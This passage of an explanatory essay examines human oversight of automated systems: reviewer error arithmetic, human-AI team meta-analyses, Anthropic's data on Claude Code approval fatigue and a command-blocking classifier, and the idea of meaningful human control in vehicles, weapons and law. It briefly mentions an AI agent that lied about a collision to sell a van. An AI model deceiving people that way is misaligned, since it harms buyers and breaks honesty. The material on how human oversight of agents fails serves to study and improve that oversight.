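(share of wrong decisions caught × number wrong) > (share of right decisions overturned × number right).

Since she catches 6 errors, she improves the result only if she overturns fewer than 6 correct decisions. The same reviewer would be useful with worse software. If 200 of the 1,000 decisions were wrong, she would catch 60 of them and overturn 40 of the 800 correct ones, leaving 180 errors.

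Counting errors assumes that all errors are equally bad. The reviewer would still be worth having if letting a wrong decision stand were more than about eight times as harmful as overturning a right one (49 divided by 6). That is plausible for the van, where a needless stop wastes a minute and failing to notice a cyclist may kill them. It is less plausible for refunds, where both mistakes cost somebody about the same amount of money.

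Experiments on people working with AI show a similar pattern. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, which measures the gap between two average scores in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples.

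People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever performed better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Where the person was better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54).

One experiment in the analysis used the same design and AI accuracy for different tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People spotting fake reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the machine. This fits Bainbridge's worry about skill, because a person who can't do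 the job is unlikely to know when the machine is doing it badly.

The overall loss may not apply to every period or kind of work. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the analysis found no overall effect among the studies from 2022 and 2023. The losses also came from tasks that involved choosing between fixed options. In tasks that involved creating something, the average result was a gain, though it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

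A larger follow-up covers generative AI, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, drew on 1,955 results from 420 papers, a set that barely overlaps with the earlier one. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35). Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. However, AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage and call for larger independent audits.

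These experiments measure accuracy rather than control. The refund reviewer has a great deal of control in one sense, since she makes the final decision in all 1,000 cases, but she can't use that power to reduce the number of mistakes. The experiments also resemble her job more than the van supervisor's. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person received the AI's input and then made the final decision, whereas the van supervisor has to notice for himself that there is a decision to make.

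### Approving an agent's actions

For a long time, Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, asked for its user's permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how supervision of Claude Code changes as users gain experience, though Anthropic is reporting on its own product. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also increased, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users (a turn lasts from when the agent starts work to when it stops).

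Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed. In the terms used for the van, users move from being in the loop to being on the loop. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a less favorable interpretation, that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the data, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but even experienced users let about 91% of turns pass without interrupting.

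An interruption also isn't necessarily a sign of good supervision. Users most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical context or corrections (32%). They also interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Anthropic's researchers couldn't read the sessions because of privacy restrictions, so they had Claude, the model inside the agent, classify why users interrupted. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The interruption rate also doesn't measure how often users failed to interrupt when they should have.

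Human supervision was less common on harder tasks. Among requests to Anthropic's models from other companies' software, some human involvement was visible in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. The true figures may be lower, since Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. But Claude Code stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This is useful if it asks at the right moments, but it can't ask about a mistake it hasn't recognised.

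Anthropic attributes the growth in automatic approval partly to accumulating trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against assuming this, because people may approve things repeatedly out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. Anthropic later published evidence for those explanations in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users approve 97% of permission requests, but this proves little by itself because most requests are probably harmless. The company therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, in which one request per session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

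Anthropic also tested an automatic classifier, a program that decides which commands to block. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, and the testers caught only 6 that it missed. Requiring human approval as well as the classifier's would therefore have blocked 943 commands, an increase of about half a percentage point.

These figures are striking, but Anthropic published them to support making the classifier the default in place of manual approval. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than programmers whose own files are at risk. The comparison also counts only dangerous commands, and Anthropic doesn't report how often harmless ones were blocked. As the refund example shows, a checker that catches nearly every dangerous action can still do more harm than good if it blocks too many harmless ones. The decline over a session is probably the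 most reliable result, because having less at stake doesn't easily explain why the testers did worse later on.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the approval request gave too little information, for example because it named a script without showing what the script would do. Even a user who reads such a request carefully can't make an informed decision. People who had no problem had no reason to file a report, so these numbers don't show how often review fails.

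Users seem to pay more attention when there is something worth judging. According to Anthropic, they reject 39% of Claude Code's plans but only 3% of its requests for individual actions. Some of those rejections may only reflect a preference for doing the work differently. But a plan arrives once and describes the whole task and the agent's goal, while requests to run commands come repeatedly and without that context. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that major agent platforms are moving beyond simple approval, towards reviewing plans in advance, flagging irreversible actions and letting people redirect an agent mid-task.

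### Rules that require a human reviewer

Many governments have nevertheless made a human reviewer a condition of using algorithms. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policy documents, 23 of them laws or proposed laws. European data protection law restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Canada requires a human to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk AI systems, and Washington State requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact decisions that use facial recognition.

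Green argues that human oversight policies have two flaws: research suggests that people can't reliably provide the oversight required, and the policies therefore make matters worse by giving agencies a false sense of security. An agency can adopt an inaccurate or unfair algorithm and say that a person checks every decision, so the algorithm gets less scrutiny than it otherwise would. When it causes harm, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the low-ranking employee who approved the decision.

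The supermarket chain could use its supervisor in the same way. It could cite his presence as a reason to let the vans onto the road, then argue after the collision that no one else needs to be investigated, because he had a button and didn't press it. But the chain gave him too many vans to watch. Under a rule that requires only that a supervisor be present, the chain would still have done its duty.

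Green's claim about reviewers has more support than his claim about legitimacy. Both the experiments on automation bias and the arithmetic of rare errors suggest that a reviewer is often a weak safeguard. His survey shows that policies treat algorithms as acceptable if a human reviews them, but it can't show how many agencies would have rejected a bad algorithm without such a policy, since some might have used it with no reviewer.

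Green would still allow human oversight, but he wants agencies to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for a decision, give evidence that the planned oversight works, and win public approval before they use it. If an algorithm violates basic rights or is untrustworthy, adding a reviewer shouldn't make it acceptable. The chain could run a comparable test by measuring how often a supervisor with ten screens stops a van in time. If he rarely does, the chain would have to show that the vans are safe without him.

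Human review can also work well under the right conditions. Green cites child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who use a risk score to help decide which families to investigate, and who overrode many of its errors. Such staff can check the score against the report about the family. The people who identified birds were already good at the task, so they and the AI did better together than either did alone. Human review can serve purposes besides accuracy. Green notes that officials such as judges and social workers need discretion because fixed rules can't anticipate every person's circumstances. People with unusual cases can explain them to an official, but may have no chance to do so if a risk score alone decides.

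In practice, supervisors often lack time. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green says the people who oversee decisions to ban Gmail accounts "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review. Giving them more time would mean hiring more people or reviewing fewer cases, which would remove some of the savings that made automation attractive.

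Suppose the refund reviewer sees the customer's receipts before the software's decision, has time to check them, and overturns a decision only when they clearly contradict it. If she catches 12 of the 20 errors and wrongly overturns 4 of the 980 right decisions, total errors fall from 20 to 12. Similar support for the van's supervisor would include camera pictures that don't pass through the van's own classification of objects, three vans to watch instead of ten, and a promise that nobody will punish him for a needless stop. He would still have had only three seconds to see the cyclist and press the button, so the van would also need a speed limit or an emergency brake that doesn't depend on him.

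## What would make human control sufficient for responsibility?

A speed cap or an automatic brake might have protected the cyclist better than the supervisor's button did, even though no person would have controlled the van when it braked. This makes it harder to say what control people need over a machine to be responsible for what it does. The term for such control, "meaningful human control", came from the debate about autonomous weapons. Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, stated the principle that humans and not computers should remain in control of decisions about lethal force, and so remain morally responsible for them. Many governments and scholars liked the principle but didn't agree on what makes control meaningful.

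Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) gave a detailed answer in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They took a theory from the philosophical debate about free will, which asks what control over their actions makes people responsible for them, and extended it to machines.

### Guidance control

The theory comes from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998). It is compatibilist, meaning it holds that people can be responsible for their actions even if these have ordinary causes, such as genes and upbringing. Fischer and Ravizza hold that a responsible person needs "guidance control", which has two conditions.

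First, the process that leads to the action must be moderately responsive to reasons, meaning that in a fairly wide range of situations it leads the agent to recognise strong reasons and act on them. Someone with severe agoraphobia may recognise a strong reason to go outside, such as a person in the street who needs help, and still be unable to act on it because of the phobia.

The process must also be the person's own. She must see that her decisions affect the world and that others may react to her because of it, and she must have good evidence for both beliefs. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result, because she knowingly chose to rely on the coin. Someone acting under brainwashing doesn't meet this condition, even if she responds to reasons very well, because the reasons are somebody else's.

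A person can have guidance control without being able to change the outcome. So a supervisor who decides not to press his button can deserve blame even if the button turns out to be disconnected, because his decision came from a process that could have responded to the danger.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous machine as part of the process through which people act. In the van's case, the process includes the software, the supervisor, the chain's rules and the layout of the street. They ask whether this whole system meets two conditions, tracking and tracing, which they modelled on Fischer and Ravizza's.

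### Tracking and tracing

Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The word comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A thermometer tracks the temperature because its reading would have been different if the room had been warmer. Let P mean that a cyclist is in the van's lane. The van tracks P if two things hold:

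- If P were true, the van would register a cyclist.
- If P were false, the van would not register one.

These conditions concern what would happen in a range of situations, so a correct answer in one doesn't prove that they hold. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that learned to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It classified new pictures correctly, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow. It would have misclassified a husky in snow as a wolf. Similarly, a van that recognised bicycles partly by the open road around them might do well in tests on open roads and then fail to recognise a bicycle beside a skip.

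Tracking requires the van to register the cyclist and to do what people have reason to want done about her. If the chain decided that its vans should leave cyclists two metres of space instead of one, the vans should start leaving two. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't require perfect tracking, and accept that people may have to decide how reliable a system must be for a given purpose.

Tracing is more familiar. A drunk driver's responsibility for his crash, like that of the driver with epilepsy, traces back to an earlier choice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea from one person's earlier choices to everyone who designs or uses a system. At least one of these people must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects.

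It matters that the same person understands both what a system can do and their own responsibility for its use. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that only the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Together they have the necessary knowledge, but no one person understands both that the weapon can't tell a farmer from a soldier and that they would be to blame for sending it where both are present. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think this leaves a responsibility gap.

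The van could pass either test and fail the other. Suppose better software lets it notice bicycles beside skips and obey traffic law and the chain's instructions in nearly every situation. Its engineers know that it can't see in heavy snow, but the contract makes the chain responsible for dealing with the weather. The chain's managers believe that the van can drive in anything, so nobody will think to keep it in the depot when it snows. This van tracks well on most days but fails the tracing test.

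Suppose the van runs the original software but has a different manager. She has read the test reports and knows that the van sometimes merges a bicycle with the object behind it. She also knows that an injured cyclist would rightly blame her, but she sends the vans out anyway because a rival delivers faster. This van passes the tracing test but fails the tracking test, because even she wants it to avoid cyclists and it doesn't reliably do so.

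The second van is a problem for the account, because its manager is plainly to blame if it hits someone. A lack of meaningful human control therefore doesn't always leave a responsibility gap. The earlier case of the drunk driver also suggests this, since he is responsible for a crash he couldn't control at the time. The manager is best described as responsible for releasing a machine that nobody adequately controlled.

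It is also unclear whether meeting both conditions is enough for responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present tracking and tracing only as necessary conditions of meaningful control. A person who understands a well-behaved system and accepts responsibility for it can be called on to explain an accident, but she may not deserve blame if she took only a reasonable risk. The two conditions are therefore better at ensuring that somebody is answerable than at establishing that somebody is to blame.

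A system can pass both tests without being good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that her weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it for a deliberately unlawful attack. They count the weapon as under meaningful human control because it responds to her reasons, even though they are bad, and she knows what she is doing.

### A hand on the switch

On this account, someone who operates the switch may have very little control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow the example of an operator who only presses a button when a light comes on and has no information to help him judge whether he should. Other operators can influence one part of a process but not the parts that matter more. The man with ten screens, for example, could stop any van but couldn't reduce the number he had to watch.

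People can also have meaningful control without directly operating a system. Some critics of autonomous weapons, such as Peter Asaro, hold that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Mark Roorda replies that commanders can keep control by following NATO's targeting procedures, which include planning an attack and choosing the means beforehand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can work at a distance in space and time, but they doubt that current procedures are enough. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to assess before launching such a weapon, including its accuracy, its ability to follow the law on that particular battlefield, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and whether her staff could switch it off immediately. A general may be unable to assess all of this, even if she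 has a duty to.

People can even control a system at a distance through its surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a vehicle unable to deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful human control if it has separate lanes where it never meets any. The van would then need no supervisor to protect cyclists from it, but cyclists might reasonably object to losing part of the road because the chain bought poor software.

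### Cars that switch between drivers

*Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) applies the tracking condition to cars that a person can either drive or hand over to software. It starts from the psychologist John Michon's model of driving, which has three levels: strategic planning, such as deciding to go home; tactical manoeuvres, such as overtaking; and operational control, such as steering and braking. If a person controls a car whenever it responds to her at any of these levels, then she controls it just by telling it to go home. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think this standard is too low, because she may have no idea how the car turns her plan into movements.

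They place reasons on a scale by how closely each one influences what the car does. An intention to brake is close to the car's behaviour, or "proximal". A plan to get home safely is more distant, and laws and social norms are more distant still. The scale includes other people's reasons as well as the driver's, since legislators and road designers also influence how cars behave.

In 2016 a Tesla in Autopilot mode failed to recognise a lorry crossing its path, and the crash killed the driver. Autopilot was a level 2 system, so he was supposed to watch the road throughout. Tesla argued that the car had behaved according to its limited capabilities and that the driver had ignored several warnings to take the wheel.

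If only proximal reasons counted, the car would have been under the driver's control, because it would have braked if he had pressed the pedal. But it didn't respond to a more distant reason, his wish to arrive alive, partly because it couldn't detect the lorry and partly because it didn't detect that he was unable to step in. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest that it could have slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane when he failed to respond. A car like that would drive with less human input but respond better to what its driver wanted. They conclude that more automation can sometimes mean more meaningful human control.

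The Tesla may have failed the tracing test too. The driver may have overestimated both the car and his own ability to take over, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio note that the name "Autopilot" can't have helped. The manufacturer understood the car's limits better but put the responsibility on the driver. Understanding and responsibility were split in the same way between the programmers and the commanders.

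### Whose reasons count?

The account requires a system to respond to the *relevant* reasons, which leaves open whose those are. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio illustrate one way to handle conflicts with a simple algorithm:

1. Respond to a proximal reason if and only if it does not conflict with a more distant one.
2. Among the reasons that rule 1 allows, respond to the most proximal.

In one of their stories, Lucy is driving home in fog when her car swerves round a wreck she hasn't seen. It overrides her intention to go straight because she has a more distant plan to get home safely. In another, John sees the wreck but doesn't feel like stopping. His car disables the steering wheel and pedals, pulls over and tells him to help. The car puts the duty to rescue people ahead of his plan to go home because the duty is more distant.

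Lucy would probably thank her car, but John would have reason to complain that his had taken him prisoner. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say they aren't necessarily recommending cars like John's, and that another algorithm could give individual freedom more weight.

The algorithm gives priority to the more distant reason, which isn't always the better one. Suppose a funeral procession is crossing the road on foot, and the supervisor wants the van to wait until the last mourner has passed. The chain has a general policy of using any gap to keep to its schedule, and no law or agreed norm settles the matter. The chain's policy is the more distant reason, so the van would drive through a gap in the procession. Most people would say the supervisor had the better reason.

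Herman Veluwenkamp argues in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022) that a system must track normative reasons, which actually count in favour of doing something. This would help with the funeral, since the schedule may motivate the chain without being a good enough reason to disturb the mourners. But then somebody must decide which reasons are good. Veluwenkamp also argues that if tracking is to play an important part in assigning responsibility, the framework is incompatible with many versions of consequentialism, the view that actions should be judged by their results. These versions hold that everyone has the same reasons, such as to reduce suffering. A van that responds to those reasons would respond to the chain's reasons no more than to anyone else's, so tracking couldn't help to show who is responsible.

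Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people who agree on the tracking condition may still disagree about whether a system meets it, because they disagree about values. This is reasonable, since no theory of control could settle how long a van should wait for a funeral. But a company then can't certify that its van is under meaningful human control without first taking a position on such questions, and the people who will share the road with the van may want a say in them.

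Conflicts between near and distant reasons also affect AI agents. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a system can respond perfectly to near reasons while failing to respond to distant ones. For example, the agent that lied about a collision to sell one of the chain's old vans did what the chain wanted in the short run but ignored the chain's interest in being a business that people could trust.

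### A name on paper

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a company can't satisfy the tracing condition just by naming a responsible person. However strict a commander's legal duty is, they say, a weapon might not be under meaningful human control if she lacks the training to understand it or doesn't see its actions as her own. They want someone who is able and motivated to prevent harm, as well as someone to blame afterwards.

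But their wording is less strict than their intention, because the person only has to be "in the position to understand" the system and her role. If the chain gives a manager a 600-page manual and an afternoon's training, it could claim that she was in that position. The truth of that claim depends on whether someone with her time and background could have learned what she needed to know.

The condition also doesn't require the person who understands the system to be able to act on that understanding. A junior engineer at the developer might know all about the van's trouble with bicycles and feel responsible for it, but have managers who ignore her emails. She has the understanding that tracing requires, but she can't change the software or recall the van, so it would be perverse to treat her as the person in control.

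Van den Hoven's earlier work on what he calls meta-task responsibility offers a partial answer. Before a flight, a pilot should check, or have others check, that the aircraft will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. If he could have checked and didn't, he may be responsible for an accident even though he was helpless once it began. Designers must make such checks possible, and they may be responsible if the fault lies in something the pilot had good reason to trust. On this view, the van's supervisor should have objected to ten screens if he knew he couldn't watch them all. But the chain chose the number, and it was in a much better position to find out whether one person could manage.

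### From philosophy to design

Critics complain that meaningful human control is too vague to help engineers. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) try to fix this by proposing four properties that designers can work towards. Applied to the van, the properties are roughly as follows.

- *An explicit moral domain.* Engineers already specify the roads and weather in which a vehicle can operate. They should also specify the situations in which it ought to operate. The van may be able to drive past a school as the children come out, but the chain could decide that it shouldn't.
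- *Compatible representations.* The people and the software need pictures of the situation that fit together. If the supervisor's screen showed the software's outline of the skip drawn over the camera image, he might notice that the outline contained a bicycle.
- *Responsibility that matches ability and authority.* The chain could hold the supervisor responsible for ten vans only if he could realistically watch ten and had the authority to take some off the road.
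- *Explicit links to people who know they are responsible.* For each street the van uses, for example, a record could show who approved it and that this person knew what she was approving.

The third property improves on the original tracing condition because it excludes the powerless engineer. It also protects the supervisor from being blamed just because he was nearest. The first property is harder to achieve, since designers have to foresee a situation before they can include or exclude it. A list with "cyclists" and "roadworks" on it might still miss a cyclist partly hidden by roadworks.

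Other researchers have tried to measure meaningful human control. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024), a study of Tesla users, describes an approach in which a car satisfies the tracking condition if its behaviour matches people's moral, strategic, tactical and operational reasons. For instance, if a driver wants a smooth lane change, the car should change lanes in a way she considers smooth. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines measurements of behaviour with questionnaires and drivers' comments, and examines how the measurements relate to drivers' experience of control.

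Drivers are good judges of whether a lane change felt smooth, but they can feel in control of a car that is about to hit a lorry. Questionnaires about drivers' experience therefore can't replace tests of what the car would do. The test results depend on which situations the testers choose. Suppose they show an automated van 1,000 bicycles, 980 on open road and 20 beside obstacles. It recognises all 980 but only 5 of the 20, for a score of 98.5%. If half the bicycles in a town full of roadworks are beside obstacles, the van will recognise only 62.5% of them (half of 100% plus half of 25%).

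Mecacci and Santoni de Sio treat tracking and tracing as criteria that a system can meet to different degrees. This seems right, and it suggests that a single score would be misleading. It would be more useful to report how well the van responds to particular reasons in particular conditions, who knows about its weaknesses, and what they can do about them.

### Two rules on human control

The US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, was issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) calls the 2012 version arguably the first official reference to human control over autonomous weapons.

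The directive doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Like Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, it allows someone to exercise judgment earlier, for example by deciding where and when to use a weapon. It also requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, which helps with tracing. But the word "appropriate" sets no minimum level of judgment, and a design that allows judgment doesn't ensure that anyone exercises it. A commander who launches a weapon she doesn't understand could fail the tracing test even if the weapon's design complied with the directive.

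American policy is also changing. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine on choosing targets. The doctrine describes a future move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. That would take people from in the loop to on the loop, although a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. In June a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA* reported. The Pentagon's definitions of autonomous weapons are disputed too. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating them without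 starting again.

The EU AI Act's rule on human oversight would cover software that the chain used to rank job applicants. It wouldn't directly cover the van, because the Act leaves road vehicles mainly to vehicle safety law. The Act also excludes military systems. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems that can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. Overseers must be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

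Article 14 comes closer than the directive to spelling out the first half of tracing, which is understanding the system. It doesn't explicitly require the second half, that the overseer knows others may hold her responsible for what the system does. Together, Articles 14 and 26 should make it harder for a company to pick a name at random, and the requirement of authority resembles Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' third property. But much of Article 14 concerns powers that a person uses while the system is running. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, those powers aren't enough, and some systems may not need them. Much therefore depends on how regulators interpret the word "effectively". If they take it to mean that oversight must succeed in practice, a company will need evidence that its reviewers catch mistakes. If they accept a trained reviewer with a stop button, Article 14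 may achieve little, because people often perform badly in that role.

No company has to comply with Article 14 yet. The EU had planned to apply it to most high-risk systems from August 2026. However, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

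### The talks on autonomous weapons

No treaty specifically regulates autonomous weapons. Countries have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 member states. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wanted negotiations on binding rules to begin by the end of 2026. Before a conference in Geneva that November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting those negotiations.

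The conference ended early on 21 November without agreeing to do so. According to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but didn't commit to making it binding. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reported that about 100 countries had wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

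Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the result a significant achievement but admitted that people could view it optimistically or pessimistically. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Activists say that armed forces have already used drones that can strike targets independently, but only in a few cases.

Even if most countries agreed to require meaningful human control, they would still have to decide what it means. Asaro's version would prohibit any weapon that attacks without a person's decision shortly beforehand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that current robots could meet their conditions on a chaotic battlefield, but they accept that a highly autonomous weapon might one day meet them in suitable operations. If a treaty used the phrase without defining it, countries could therefore sign it while disagreeing about which weapons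 it banned.

Some observers and former military officials think countries should be ready to consider negotiating outside the convention, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Governments did this to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. No single country could block a treaty on autonomous weapons in such negotiations, but the treaty would bind only the countries that joined. The United States, Russia and Israel never joined either earlier ban.

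## How are opacity and bias like the problem of control?

Arguments about meaningful human control mostly concern people who operate machines, such as drivers and commanders. But who is in control also matters to the people affected by a machine, who may never see it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Müller compares autonomy to two other problems with AI, opacity and bias, because all three concern power relations. A system is opaque to a person who cannot know how it reached its output. It is biased if it systematically relies on a factor that is irrelevant to the decision, often to one group's disadvantage.

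Müller states the parallel in a sentence and moves on, so a reader has to fill in the argument. A remark later in the same entry helps. Following the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, Müller recommends asking who is exposed to a risk, who may benefit from it and who takes the decisions. A mountaineer climbing alone is all three. When a bank uses software to screen loan applicants, the bank decides and gets the benefit of fast, cheap decisions, while the applicants bear much of the cost of mistakes. That puts them in the bank's power, and three things can keep the power in check:

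1. Somebody can change a decision that is going wrong.
2. Somebody can tell an applicant why the decision went against her, so that she can dispute it.
3. The decision depends only on factors that are relevant to it.

Autonomy weakens the first check, opacity the second and bias the third. On this reading, the three problems are alike in their effect on the applicant, who loses a protection against a bad decision while the bank keeps the benefits.

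### A refused loan

Suppose a baker asks her bank for a £12,000 loan to replace an oven. The bank sends her details to scoring software that it rents from a developer, and automatically refuses anyone who scores below 620. She scores 604. A minute later she gets an email saying her application was unsuccessful.

No employee looked at her case, and the manager who chose the cut-off months ago has never heard of her. She could have shown a loan officer her new contract to supply bread to a hotel, but the online form had no place for it. Trystan Goetze gives a similar example in the Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*. A student with no credit history may qualify for a special offer and can mention this to a financial adviser, but software can use only the kinds of information its designers built it to receive.

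The baker also doesn't know why she was unsuccessful, so she can't tell whether to correct an error, pay off a credit card or give up. She is unaware that the software gave her a lower score because of her postcode.

Goetze connects autonomy to the control condition, because nobody approves the software's decisions, and opacity to the knowledge condition, because nobody may be able to predict them. This gives the bank only a limited excuse, since it knowingly took the risk of using a score it couldn't explain. Opacity is a bigger problem for answerability, because the bank may deserve blame for buying the score and still be unable to tell the baker why she didn't get her loan.

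Bias fits this scheme less well. A loan officer who deliberately rejects every applicant from the baker's district has both control and knowledge, so he is clearly to blame. Bias raises the same difficulty as autonomy and opacity only when it affects a decision without anyone having chosen it.

### Opaque to whom?

Like technical autonomy, opacity is a relation, so a description of the scoring software as opaque should say to whom. It is opaque to the baker because the bank told her nothing. It is opaque to the bank because the developer sends only the score and treats the formula as a trade secret. It may also be opaque to the developer, because if the software is a neural network, its engineers can inspect every number in it without knowing which patterns in the data those numbers capture. Müller calls this "standard opacity", and mentions philosophers who think that some systems have a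 deeper kind that nobody can remove even in principle.

Only the developer's ignorance needs better science to fix it. The bank could remove much of the baker's ignorance by writing her a longer email, and a stricter contract or a law could remove much of the bank's.

*State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin case, was about secrecy. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. According to FindLaw's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, the sentencing judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a Northpointe program that predicts reoffending by comparing a defendant with a group of similar people. COMPAS rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison, according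 to ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*.

Northpointe wouldn't disclose the formula for COMPAS. An expert witness for Loomis testified that the court didn't know how COMPAS had compared Loomis with other people, or even whether those people came from Wisconsin, New York or California. So the score was opaque to the defendant and the judge, whether or not the formula was too complicated to understand.

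The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in July 2016. It pointed out that Loomis could check the answers and criminal records that went into the score. It also relied on the judge's other grounds for ruling out probation. The judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. But the court ruled that a score may not determine how long or severe a sentence is, or be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community. Reports must also carry warnings that the formula is secret, that nobody has validated the program for Wisconsin, and that some studies question whether it rates black offenders too high (*Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing*, Today's General Counsel).

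The ruling protects the judge's control over the sentence better than it protects the defendant's ability to argue. By checking the inputs, Loomis could discover that the program had counted a conviction he didn't have, but not that it gave absurd weight to one he did have. The warnings have a similar weakness, since a judge can learn from them what she doesn't know but not how to allow for it. And when a judge says that a score merely confirmed her own view, neither she nor anyone else can easily check whether that is true.

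### Causes and reasons

Even a full explanation may not be the kind the baker needs. Müller distinguishes the causes that lead to a decision from the reasons a rational agent would give for it, and says that responsibility depends on the reasons. The causes of the baker's refusal include her income and her postcode. Her income is at least a relevant reason for refusing the loan, because it affects whether she can repay, but her postcode is not relevant if people with the same finances would be equally likely to repay on either side of the postcode boundary.

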